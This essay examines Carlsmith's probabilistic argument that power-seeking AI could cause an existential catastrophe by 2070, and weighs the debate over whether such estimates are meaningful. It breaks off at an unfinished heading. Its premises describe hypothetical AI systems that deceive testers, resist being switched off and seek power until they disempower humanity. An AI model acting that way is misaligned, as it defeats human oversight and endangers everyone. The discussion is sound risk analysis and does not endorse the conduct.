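# Carlsmith's Case for Putting Probabilities on the Premises of AI Existential Risk

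## What did Carlsmith estimate, and why did he use numbers?

Some researchers and philosophers think that advanced AI could cause an existential catastrophe, an event that drastically and lastingly reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. Extinction is one example. Another might be people surviving but permanently losing control of their affairs to machines. The usual argument is that whatever goal an AI system has, it will tend to do better with more money, more computing hardware and nobody able to switch it off, so a very capable system with the wrong goal may try to gain this kind of power at people's expense. Philosophers call the general claim instrumental convergence.

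In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) divided this argument into six premises, put a probability on each, and multiplied them to get about a 5% chance of such a catastrophe by 2070. He chose that date to remind readers that they or their children should live to see who was right. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. Critics still work from his premises. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) uses them to state the argument, then contends that no leading defence of instrumental convergence is strong enough to support it.

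Carlsmith's probabilities are subjective credences. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability, and a person can hold one without having counted anything. In *Understanding Subjective Probabilities*, a character called Alice says the household will probably run out of butter by tonight. Bob objects that she has no record of daily butter consumption and no model of how much butter each meal takes, but Alice can still reasonably say "probably". If she puts the probability at 70%, that number describes her degree of belief, and it is evidence about the butter only to the extent that she is good at predicting when butter will run out.

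Suppose she wants to know the chance of a dinner without butter, which requires that the butter runs out and that the shop has closed by the time anyone notices. For the second part she needs a conditional probability, which is the probability of a claim assuming that certain other claims are true. If butter mostly runs out when somebody bakes late, the shop is more likely to be shut on those evenings than on an ordinary one, so she should use the figure for those evenings. If that figure is 50%, the chance of both is 0.7 × 0.5, or 35%. In symbols, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A), where the bar means "given". Carlsmith's calculation applies this rule five times in a row.

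Carlsmith refers readers to a footnote in another work for how to understand such probabilities, very probably one in his earlier report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020). There he asks readers to take his probabilities as levels of confidence, not as claims about frequencies, statistics, or "propensities" (physical tendencies, like that of a loaded die to land on six).

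### The six premises

Carlsmith's premises concern APS systems, which are AIs with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, and it understands reasonably well what it would gain by having power over people and its surroundings. The premises also refer to misaligned power-seeking, in which an AI gains or keeps power in ways its designers did not intend, because of problems with its objectives. In *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, a talk from March 2022, Carlsmith illustrates misalignment with an employee who cleverly steals the firm's money. This employee is competent but has the wrong aims, unlike one who fails at the job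 by giving a bad presentation.

Each premise after the first assumes that all the earlier ones are true. These are the 2021 figures.

1. *By 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build APS systems: 65%.* This is Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress, informed by Open Philanthropy's investigations and by expert opinion. He does not argue for it in the report, and he invites readers with other forecasts to substitute their own.
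2. *There will be strong incentives to build them: 80%.* He expects planning and strategic awareness to be necessary, or at least very helpful, for many jobs that people want AI to do. Most of the other 20% is the possibility that collections of narrow, specialised systems do those jobs instead.
3. *It will be much harder to build APS systems that avoid misaligned power-seeking in the situations they actually meet than to build ones that fall into it but still look attractive to deploy: 40%.* Developers choose systems for their measured behaviour, without directly controlling or understanding their objectives. On the other side, training against visible power-seeking may go a long way, and Carlsmith expects ordinary tests to expose many bad systems unless those systems actively deceive the testers.
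4. *Some deployed systems will seek power in misaligned ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage between them: 65%.* If premises 2 and 3 hold, dangerous but tempting systems are within reach. He expects the less responsible actors to use them and the rest to feel pressure to keep up. His main doubt is that smaller accidents will have prompted a response first.
5. *This power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity: 40%.* A trillion dollars is about six Hurricane Katrinas, a long way short of losing the world. But a society that has already let things go that far is, in his view, in dire trouble.
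6. *That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe: 95%.* He thinks it very likely, and admits that he has not thought about this premise very much.

The multiplication runs as follows.

| Claims that must all be true | Credence in the newest claim | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems are feasible by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| ... and incentives to build them are strong | 80% | 52% |
| ... and safe ones are much harder to build | 40% | 20.8% |
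| ... and deployed ones do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| ... and they disempower nearly everyone | 40% | 5.4% |
| ... and this is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the last figure to about 5%. The product of the first four premises shows that in 2021 he in effect gave a roughly one-in-seven chance to a trillion-dollar disaster of this kind. Premises 3 and 5 lower the total the most. If he had been certain of both, it would have been 32%. A reader who is certain that people will be able to build APS systems by 2070 can drop the 65%, which raises the result to about 8%.

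The product is a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. Someone might build such systems out of scientific curiosity, even without a strong incentive, or deploy a dangerous one by accident. Carlsmith would add "maybe" a percentage point or two for cases like these, and calls the adjustment especially unprincipled. In a note added in May 2022, he put his overall estimate above 10%.

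### The case for stating a number

In section 8, Carlsmith writes that he offers numbers mostly because he thinks they are preferable to purely qualitative terms, such as "significant risk", for communicating his current best guesses and making disagreement productive. He asks readers to hold the numbers very lightly and hopes they are better than nothing.

Two people can agree that there is a "significant risk" without discovering that one means 2% and the other 60%. Giving each premise its own probability lets a reader who thinks Carlsmith's estimate is too low show where she disagrees. If she assigns premise 3 a probability of 90% and accepts his other numbers, her total is about 11.6%, and both know that they should discuss how hard it is to build safe systems.

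Carlsmith's practice implies something like the view that writing down six probabilities disciplines a person's thinking and leads to sounder beliefs, though he does not argue for this at length. In an appendix, he restates the argument with fewer premises and in optimistic wording to check his figures against each other, and he says in a footnote there that he found this at least somewhat helpful. He went a little further in the 2022 talk, where he called assigning the numbers a useful exercise, to be treated with a lot of scepticism, and encouraged listeners who were forming a view to try some numbers of their own and see what came of it. He recommends the exercise from experience and offers no evidence that it makes anyone more accurate.

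Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked, also had a habit of putting numbers on hard questions. In its advice to writers on "reasoning transparency", Muehlhauser (2017) asks authors to indicate how confident they are in each major claim. He thinks ordinary words are often enough, but that a probability is sometimes worth the extra effort, partly because readers interpret words like "plausible" differently. One of his examples is his own table of probabilities that various animals are conscious. He included the figures because such estimates were a major goal of the project, but warned readers alongside them that he could hardly justify them and that they might be unstable. Carlsmith gave a similar warning when he called his own figure a "highly-unstable, subjective estimate".

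Carlsmith cites the philosopher Toby Ord on the drawbacks of vague language. In *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk, Ord (2020) suggests that some people avoid numbers because they prefer the "cloak of vagueness" of ordinary language. He would rather be pinned down, so that others can see whether they can improve on his view. He makes the fuller case in his sixth chapter, where he points out that some readers take "highly unlikely" to mean one in four and others one in 50, so much of the work that went into an estimate doesn't reach them. The phrase also changes its meaning with the stakes. People hear it as "small enough to set aside", which is a bad reading when a chance of one in 50 concerns the whole human future. Ord adds that without numbers, nobody can reason clearly about which of two risks is larger. Even *The case against assigning probabilities to existential risk* credits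 him with the point that a "grave risk" could be anything from 1% to 99%.

This supports the first of Carlsmith's two purposes well. The ambiguity of such phrases makes it harder for readers to know what a writer means, and a number removes much of that ambiguity. But a number can express a poor guess as clearly as a good one, so Ord's argument doesn't show whether the guess deserves much weight.

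Carlsmith makes a broader point in the report's preliminaries, though he does not present it as a defence of his percentages. He has some sympathy with people who distrust any thinking about events decades away, but he thinks people can do better than "brute agnosticism". He points out that anyone who cares about the future and can try to influence it will often express "bets" about it through their actions, even without explicit forecasts.

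For example, a homeowner who declines to pay $500 a year to insure a $200,000 house against total loss by flood is acting as if the yearly chance of that flood were below about one in 400, leaving aside any extra she would pay for peace of mind. This is so even if she has never thought about the probability. A foundation that spends nothing on AI safety, or a great deal, is in a similar position. The remark is a good answer to the idea that declining to forecast is neutral. It gives less support to any particular figure, because an action usually fits a wide range of probabilities. The homeowner would make the same choice if the chance were one in 500 or one in 50,000.

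### Carlsmith's own caveats

Carlsmith does not think he has stated the premises precisely enough for a prediction market, where contracts pay out if an event happens and someone must be able to judge whether it did. A judge could use the trillion-dollar threshold in premise 4, but "strong incentives" and "much harder" are too vague to judge. This weakens the argument that numbers make communication clearer, since two people who give premise 3 different probabilities may have different claims in mind. Carlsmith concedes this in a footnote, but replies that one person working through the argument can keep to a single interpretation, and that the overall probability of permanent human disempowerment by 2070 is less ambiguous than the steps. He would welcome more precise premises, but warns that very exact wording can exclude scenarios that ought to count.

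Some of his doubts concern the whole picture rather than any one premise. The story strikes him as "a very specific way things could go", and he has a sense that such visions of the future generally turn out wrong, often in ways that nobody discussing them had considered. He also notes that the friends and colleagues he talks to most about AI risk are in that circle largely because the risk worries them. The same is true of him, since he chose to work on existential risk and to write the report. Both points suggest his estimate may be too high. He says he tried to allow for them "hazily" in the figures, so a reader who lowers the 5% for the same reasons may be counting them twice.

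Carlsmith reports that his central estimate moves between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations are on his mind. When he tried low-end and high-end probabilities for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, according to the published text. The 1% is probably a misprint for 0.1%, the figure he gave in online replies to early readers. It would be odd if deliberately low inputs gave a result no lower than the estimate he reaches in some ordinary moods.

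A range that wide doesn't require extreme views. Someone who gave every premise 86% would arrive at 40%, while 46% for each would give 1%, and 32% would give 0.1%. When Carlsmith instead drew the inputs at random from ranges, the spread narrowed somewhat, because the draws are seldom all low at once. He adds that this method misses certain correlations. If whatever makes a person too optimistic about one premise also makes them too optimistic about the next, extreme results are more common than random draws suggest. He sees the instability as another reason not to put much weight on the numbers, and notes that one might find the variation towards higher risk especially worrying.

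Ord had given a similar warning about his own figures. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes him asking readers not to treat the figures as precise or completely objective, and saying they were meant to show the right order of magnitude. Carlsmith says his central estimate can move by an order of magnitude with his mood.

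## Are the numbers more exact than the evidence allows?

In 1961, before authorising the Bay of Pigs invasion, President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff whether a force of Cuban exiles could topple Fidel Castro. Among themselves the chiefs put the chance at about 30%, but they wrote to the president that the plan had "a fair chance of success". General David Gray, who drafted the report, later said they had expected people to read this as "not too good", but Kennedy read it as good odds. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) retells the episode before testing the usual defence of such wording, that world politics is too complicated for anything more exact.

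One objection to Carlsmith's estimates is spurious precision, meaning that he states them more exactly than his evidence warrants. Objectors might ask what he could know that makes premise 4 65% likely rather than 60% or 70%. They may mean that the number carries no more information than a word like "likely". They may also mean that it does harm, because readers mistake it for a measurement or because writing it down makes the author overconfident. Either complaint can be right without the other, since readers may misread even an informative estimate, and a meaningless digit may mislead nobody.

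### How much accuracy do words lose?

Friedman and colleagues analyzed 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015 in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The forecasts were percentages on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. The researchers imitated vaguer language by rounding each forecast to the midpoint of the range that a phrase covers. With three levels of confidence, for instance, every forecast above 67% became 83.3%.

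They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who says 60% scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if the event happens and 0.6² = 0.36 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The table shows how much rounding raised the score on average. Superforecasters are the top 2% of performers in each year.

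| Language imitated | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Seven phrases, with narrow ranges at both ends | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven phrases with equal ranges | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Three levels of confidence | 11.8% | 236.1% |
| Two categories, as with "we judge that..." | 31.4% | 562.0% |

The superforecasters' percentage losses look enormous partly because their original error was so small. Across the whole group, replacing numbers with seven well-chosen phrases loses very little accuracy, but looser language causes serious losses. Carlsmith's "significant risk" is looser still, because it has no agreed range.

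These results don't justify every digit. The average superforecaster could reliably distinguish about eleven levels of probability, each roughly nine percentage points wide. Carlsmith gives his probabilities in multiples of five, which is more precise than that, but his conclusion depends very little on the extra precision. Rounding each of his six probabilities to the nearest of seven equally spaced levels lowers their product from 5.1% to 3.8%, and using only two levels (25% and 75%) lowers it to 2.0%. Both results fall inside the range over which he says his central estimate varies with his mood.

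Rounding the final answer does more damage. In the seven-phrase scheme with equal ranges, "remote" covers everything from 0 to 14%, so a reader who sees only that word can't tell 5% from 0.1%. When the researchers rounded forecasts in this lowest range, superforecasters became much less accurate, but the median error across all forecasters fell slightly, so exact small probabilities from ordinary forecasters were often no more accurate than rounded ones.

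### Do numbers mislead the people who read or write them?

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested the complaint that numbers do harm on 407 national security professionals, most of them US military officers, and 3,017 people recruited online. In one experiment, participants read about a proposed operation, such as a hostage rescue, and rated their support for it on a seven-point scale. Some read that the hostages were "likely" to be at a compound, and others read that the chance was 65%. If numbers create an illusion of rigour, those given the percentage should have supported the operation more strongly.

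People who saw numbers were, if anything, more cautious than those who saw words. Among online participants, support for acting was 0.45 points lower on average with numbers. In one group of 199 officials, support was 4.52 with numbers and 5.33 with words, and willingness to wait for more information was about a point higher with numbers. In the main sample of 208 officials, support was only 0.10 points lower with numbers, a difference that could easily be chance. More caution isn't always better, and the researchers leave open whether people were weighing the risks more carefully or simply disliked acting on figures. All participants in the hostage scenario also read that the analysts' judgments were subjective and based on incomplete information. Carlsmith gives his readers a similar warning, but someone who reads his 5% in a headline may never see it.

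Producing numbers was riskier than reading them. In the other experiment, participants judged 35 statements, mostly factual ones such as whether Russia's economy grew in 2014, using either percentages or seven set phrases. After the researchers put both kinds of answer on a common scale, officials who used percentages had 14% higher error than those who used phrases, and online participants who used percentages had 11% higher error. People also gave more extreme answers when they used percentages. Officials' answers were on average 26 points from 50% with percentages and 19 points with phrases.

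The size of this penalty depends on how the phrases are translated. It shrinks to 6% for officials and 4% for online participants when the phrases are given the meanings people usually attach to them. It came mostly from the weakest participants, and the better half of each sample showed no significant difference. Friedman and colleagues suspect that training or more effort would remove much of the problem.

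A later and larger study gives some support to that idea. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) surveyed 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true less than 60% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, so most would have done better by answering 50% every time. Randomly chosen participants first spent about two minutes reading how overconfident earlier participants had been. They averaged 0.274, against 0.291 for the rest. That is a real gain for two minutes' reading, but as a group they would still have scored better by answering 50% every time, and it is unclear from a single survey whether the gain lasts.

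The officials who answered in words were also overconfident. Statements they called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time. Numbers may make overconfidence worse, but avoiding them doesn't eliminate it. Friedman also found that officials were biased towards believing whatever a question proposed. When he gave different officials two statements that could not both be true, the average probabilities for the two added up to 110%.

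It is unclear how much of this applies to an AI catastrophe. The average tournament forecast came 76 days before its question closed, while Carlsmith was looking almost fifty years ahead. The organisers worded their questions so that judges could settle them, which Carlsmith says he has not done for his premises. Most of the questions in the two surveys were about present facts. Friedman and colleagues found that precise numbers remained valuable across the time spans they studied, but they say they can't draw conclusions from their data about forecasts several years out. They also found that people who had answered more questions could make finer distinctions, and nobody can get that practice with AI catastrophes. The tournament therefore shows that subjective numbers can carry information on hard questions without a statistical model, but not that Carlsmith had such information to put into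 his.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think that nobody has the evidence to support such numbers. Their paper *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) starts from the principle that a government owes people reasons when it restricts what they may do, and that a bare number isn't a reason. If they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, everyone would ask for the evidence. They see only three ways for a forecaster to persuade a sceptic, and argue that all three fail for AI existential risk.

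One way to estimate a probability is to count past cases. A car insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, called a reference class. Choosing the class always takes some judgment, and for cars the choice might shift the estimate by 20%. For AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. The two authors say none of these provides any evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

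A forecaster without past cases might still have a reliable theory. Nobody has watched an asteroid end a civilisation, but astronomers know how the frequency of impacts falls as their size grows, and data from nuclear tests help show how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. AI risk depends on technical progress and on how people govern it, and no tested theory covers either. Some researchers estimate when advanced AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain, which Carlsmith's 2020 report tried to estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor find such assumptions far shakier than those behind the asteroid estimates, and point out that they don't address whether people could control advanced AI.

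The remaining basis for a forecast is the forecaster's own judgment, backed by a track record. The authors cite a 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risk, where estimates differed by a factor of a hundred or more. They argue that track records can't show whom to believe, using an example with the Brier score and the logarithmic score. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. If the event happens, a forecast of 50% scores −0.69, a forecast of 1% scores −4.6, and a forecast of 0% scores negative infinity.

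Two hypothetical forecasters, F and G, judge separate sets of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does too, except that he says 1% whenever the true probability is lower, even if it is one in a million. For a 95% chance of their scores showing that F is better, each would need to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score.

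The numbers are so large because only one event in a hundred has a true probability below 1%, and on those events G's mistake barely worsens his score. If his floor is ε, F's average advantage per forecast is about ε²/4 under the logarithmic score and ε³/3 under the Brier score. With ε = 0.01, that is 0.000025 and 0.0000003. Luck matters far more, because the variance of a single score is about 0.1. Over N forecasts, luck shifts the average by about √(0.1/N), which shrinks to the size of F's advantage only when N is around 1/ε⁴ under the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ under the Brier score.

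The authors go too far in concluding that nobody can detect a habit of overrating rare dangers. Their calculation compares overall scores, which G's errors on rare events barely change because he makes no mistake in the other 99% of cases. Someone could instead collect only the events that G puts at 1%. Their true probability averages 0.5%, so about five in every thousand will happen, where G's forecasts imply ten. A few thousand such events would usually be enough to reveal the error. But they would have to be other kinds of rare event, and skill at judging those may not carry over to AI, which is the reference class problem again.

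Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to study it, which is close to Carlsmith's worry about his own circle. The logarithmic score also heavily penalizes a forecast near zero if the event happens, so an unsure forecaster does better to lean towards the top of her range. For example, someone torn equally between 1% and one in a million should report the mean, about 0.5%. This isn't obviously a bias, though, because a person deciding how much to spend on prevention would normally want the mean too.

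Narayanan and Kapoor add that even a sound number may not convey much. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she called herself a techno-optimist because she put the probability of AI doom at only 15%. This bewildered experts. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve the label for someone whose figure was about a thousand times lower. They think experts express vague fears as exact-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears.

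A similar thing happened in September 2026, after Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) said that such a figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside a lab, but that outsiders hear it as they would hear an aircraft maker's head of safety giving one-in-ten odds of disaster. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning AI researcher whose own figure is 10% to 20%, has said that anyone who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess" (Axios, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026).

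Kennedy didn't know what probability his advisers had in mind about the Bay of Pigs, whereas Khan's listeners knew hers exactly and were surprised that she called it optimism. Because she gave a number, they could see a disagreement that the word "optimist" alone would have hidden, which is much of what Carlsmith wants from numbers. But the number couldn't settle how worried anyone should be at 15%.

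### Replies

Supporters of forecasting answer that people who refuse to write down probabilities still rely on them. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and they recommend policies that help "even if the risk is negligible". Both phrases express judgments of likelihood, but less clearly than numbers would. Governments also have to plan for other events that lack a good reference class, such as a war turning nuclear.

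Stating beliefs as numbers can also show that they are inconsistent, even when nobody can check them against the world. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk of AI catastrophe at one in a million. She also thinks there is a 1% chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack will black out the United States for a day, and says that if it happened she would raise her estimate to one in a thousand. Then her estimate today should be at least 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is ten times what she said. She has to revise at least one of the three numbers. Finding the inconsistency is useful, but her revised estimates could still be wrong.

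Supporters add that a forecaster who has repeatedly been right about the pace of AI progress has earned some trust. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for forecasts of milestones such as test results and economic effects, but deny that it applies to forecasts of extinction. The tournament evidence gives no reason to think they are wrong.

If the forecasts are unreliable, we should also be less confident that the risk is low. One reader of the essay asked how its authors could be confident that restrictions are unnecessary if the forecasts are so poor. They had partly answered in a footnote, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit people's freedom. That is a defensible rule for governments, but it isn't evidence that the danger is small. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) rejects the demand for better probabilities before acting, because doing nothing is also a choice and officials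 often have only rough and contested expert judgments. The engineers who warned about the space shuttle *Challenger* also had no large statistical trials to rely on.

*Probing the Improbable* (2008) expresses the point mathematically. If a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, the chance of a mistake in the report may be far larger. Writing A for "the argument is sound" and X for the catastrophe, P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A). The report's figure is P(X | A). If there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is unsound, and one in a thousand of catastrophe if it is, the total probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

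Allowing for the chance that an argument is unsound can greatly change a tiny estimate, but it hardly changes Carlsmith's. If his argument has a 10% chance of being unsound, and the risk in that case is 1%, his 5% becomes 4.6%. Doubt about the argument can lower a figure of that size as easily as raise it. Ignorance can also push estimates too high. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* gives the example of a man who is asked how likely a supervolcanic eruption at Yellowstone is in the next fifty years. He knows nothing about volcanoes and thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that there won't be one, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about one in 14,000, and his ignorance was no reason to choose either 5% or zero.

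Carlsmith and his critics disagree less than this suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor object to using these probabilities in public policy, but not to forecasting AI risk as an academic activity. They accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers, and they largely agree that giving a unique event a probability is fine in principle. They ask forecasters to explain their process and evidence, and Carlsmith gives his reasons for most of his premises. He wrote for a private grant-maker, and he says that his main point "isn't the specific numbers" but that the risk is disturbingly substantial. He leaves what to do about it as a further question.

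Carlsmith and Narayanan and Kapoor still disagree about whether a number adds anything once the reasons are stated. Narayanan and Kapoor would drop "the charade of quantification". They prefer the bluntness of the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk, which contains no probability, though they strongly disagree with its substance. Carlsmith thinks such a sentence leaves readers guessing how large a risk its author has in mind.

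## Do anchors and the number of premises distort the result?

The probability a person gives can depend heavily on how somebody asks for it. Evidence comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and superforecasters spent four months explaining their estimates to each other (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). The organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates. When asked for a percentage, the graduates gave a median estimate of 5% for human extinction by 2100, and 2% for extinction through AI.

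In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample filled in the X in a "1-in-X" chance after reading ten other probabilities, including those of a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median answers were now 1 in 15 million for extinction, which is 750,000 times lower than 5%, and 1 in 30 million for extinction through AI.

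This looks like anchoring, in which a number people have already seen influences their later estimate. But the organisers changed both the form of the answer and the examples, so it is unclear which mattered more. The rare events may have lowered people's answers, but the percentage format may also have raised them, since people mostly see percentages between 1 and 99. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but extremely unlikely may write 5% because it feels like a small number. To separate the two effects, researchers could give one group the lightning example as 0.0003%, and ask another for a 1-in-X answer after showing them only common events, such as rolling a six.

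It isn't obvious which answers are distorted. Someone who writes 1 in 15 million after reading those examples is claiming that extinction this century is less likely than a random baby becoming president. She can ask herself whether she believes that, whereas someone who writes 5% has no such comparison to check her answer against.

Carlsmith's method gives some protection here. All six of his credences lie between 40% and 95%, a range where people are used to percentages, and he got the small final number by multiplying them. The method also makes very low totals hard to reach. A person who gives each of the six premises at least 20% can't get a total under about one in 16,000, even if she thinks the real risk is one in a million.

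### Were the experts anchored too?

The tournament's background material on AI, which included Ord's and Carlsmith's figures, listed seven earlier estimates of the risk. Four were 5%, and the others were 1 in 10, "0 to 10%" and 0.05%. The AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 was 3%. Some readers of the results suspect that the experts were reluctant to give estimates far from those listed.

That is only a suspicion, because no group of experts made forecasts without seeing the list. The superforecasters had the same material, and their median was 0.38%. Many of the experts probably held similar views before they arrived. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Shared beliefs could explain both the list and the experts' answers. If the list did affect estimates,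 it may have lowered them rather than raised them. One participant, who put the risk at 22%, thought others had treated Ord's and Carlsmith's numbers as the pessimists' position and hadn't wanted to go higher.

Superforecasters' later record gives little support to the idea that they resist anchors better than experts do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which covers 38 questions settled by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Near-term accuracy is an indirect test of resistance to anchors, but this result is a reason not to assume that the group further from 5% had the better judgment.

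Whether it would help to avoid numbers altogether depends on what an anchor changes. People in the public survey may have thought extinction "very unlikely" throughout, and the anchor may have changed only the number they attached to that phrase. In that case the phrase would have been more stable than the number, though still vague in the way Ord objects to. If the anchor changed how worried they were, it would have distorted their words too, and nobody could have measured the effect from words alone. The organisers found it by comparing two sets of numbers.

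The experiment is a strong reason to distrust quick estimates of the probability of a remote danger. It is weaker evidence against Carlsmith's 5%, which he reached after a long analysis. Still, he and his readers had seen other people's estimates, and nobody knows what number he would have given without seeing them.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each, for an overall chance of about 2%. Trump won the nomination the next year. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on AI risk, uses this as an example of what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone splits a claim into many steps, gives each step too low a probability or wrongly treats the steps as independent, and multiplies the probabilities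 to get a result that is much too low.

One surprising result doesn't refute a 2% forecast. But a candidate who is still winning after three stages has shown he is stronger than the forecaster thought, so his chance at the fourth should be above 50%.

Carlsmith raises the same worry about his own argument, since people may find it hard to imagine properly that the earlier premises have come true. Suppose two claims each have a 50% chance of being true. If they are independent, the chance of both is 25%. If the second is 90% likely once the first is true, the chance of both is 45%, and someone who forgets to update will still estimate 25%, which is too low by almost half.

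Carlsmith does update, saying that the probability of premise 4, a trillion dollars of damage, "goes up a lot" once premises 2 and 3 are true. Whether he updates enough is a matter of judgment, and the total is sensitive to it. If he had assigned 80% to premise 4 and 60% to premise 5, instead of 65% and 40%, his total would have been 9.5% instead of 5%.

People may also be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability. Someone who thinks a claim is 50% likely and splits it into two equally likely steps needs to give each step about 71%. If she gives each 60%, their product is 36%. With six steps, she needs to give each about 89%. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, made this objection in his review of Carlsmith's report, arguing that high numbers feel overconfident even where they are warranted.

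The same caution can also make the final probability too high. Suppose five premises are certain and the sixth has a one in 1,000 chance. Someone who keeps every estimate between 10% and 90% will calculate 0.9⁵ × 0.1, or 5.9%, which is 59 times too high. For a reader who thinks AI is extremely unlikely to be able to disempower everyone, this error matters more than the one Soares describes.

The third problem on Carlsmith's list is that the conclusion can be true even when a premise is false, which makes the product of his probabilities a lower bound. But he says he would be "a *lot* less worried" about the next half-century if he learned that one of his premises was false, so he evidently thinks most of the danger comes from scenarios in which all six are true.

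Soares thinks it may be more natural to see the risk as disjunctive, meaning that any one of many failures would be enough. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who also reviewed the report, makes a related point. He compares AI policy to a strategy board game, in which players often aim for a position from which they are confident of winning. He would ask how likely the world is to reach a state in which no developer will release an AI that disempowers humanity. He thinks Carlsmith's wording makes readers picture one system or a few and overlook how many developers there may be. If 20 developers each had an independent 10% chance of releasing such a system, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

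Carlsmith replied that the chance of a good future is too broad a question, because it also covers human misuse of well-behaved AI, disappointing outcomes without obvious catastrophe, and dangers unrelated to AI. He agreed that the state Lifland describes is important and that the report could have stressed it more. Lifland answered that even someone who only wants to avoid obvious catastrophes needs to know which states would be stable.

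Lifland's suggestion would probably make people take the number of developers more seriously, but it can produce the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse. Suppose safety requires five things to go right, and each really has a 95% chance given the others. The chance of safety is then 77%. Someone too cautious to say more than 80% for each will estimate the chance of safety at 33% and greatly exaggerate the danger.

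### Carlsmith's replies and his appendix

Carlsmith's general reply is that using fewer premises can also distort the result, because a person who answers one question about whether AI will cause a catastrophe may overlook how many things have to happen first. He adds that a bias in one method doesn't show that another method is better, and that some events do require many conditions. These are good replies to anyone who would throw out the calculation and trust a direct guess, but they don't show that his own six numbers are free of the bias.

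Carlsmith tries to check this in an appendix, where he cuts the argument to three premises. He gives 65% to APS systems being feasible by 2070, 35% to safe ones being much harder to build, and 20% to deployed systems disempowering humans on a catastrophic scale. The product is 4.6%, which he rounds to 5%. The 35% is lower than the 40% in the long version because he no longer assumes strong incentives to build APS systems, and without them he thinks a dangerous system is less likely to look attractive to deploy.

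He also turns the argument around to ask how people might avoid the catastrophe. APS systems may not be feasible (35%). If they are, safe ones may not be much harder to build (65%). If they are much harder, the dangerous ones may still not disempower humanity (80%). The chances of escaping at each point add up:

0.35 + (0.65 × 0.65) + (0.65 × 0.35 × 0.80) = 95.5%

This is the same belief as before, but a reader now sees three chances to be safe instead of three steps towards disaster.

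The three-premise total should be at least as high as the six-premise one, because every future that fits all six premises also fits the three. It is slightly lower, at 4.6% against 5.1%, but the gap is well within rounding error and doesn't matter much.

The bigger weakness is that Carlsmith already knew his answer. He says he tried to make his probabilities consistent across the versions. He also doubts that the exercise reduces bias much, partly because he was used to thinking in six premises. A stronger test would give the three-premise version to one random group of readers and the six-premise version to another. Carlsmith thinks it might also be valuable to split the argument into many more premises to reveal any hidden conditions, but he doesn't attempt it.

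### Why did the superforecasters' numbers disagree?

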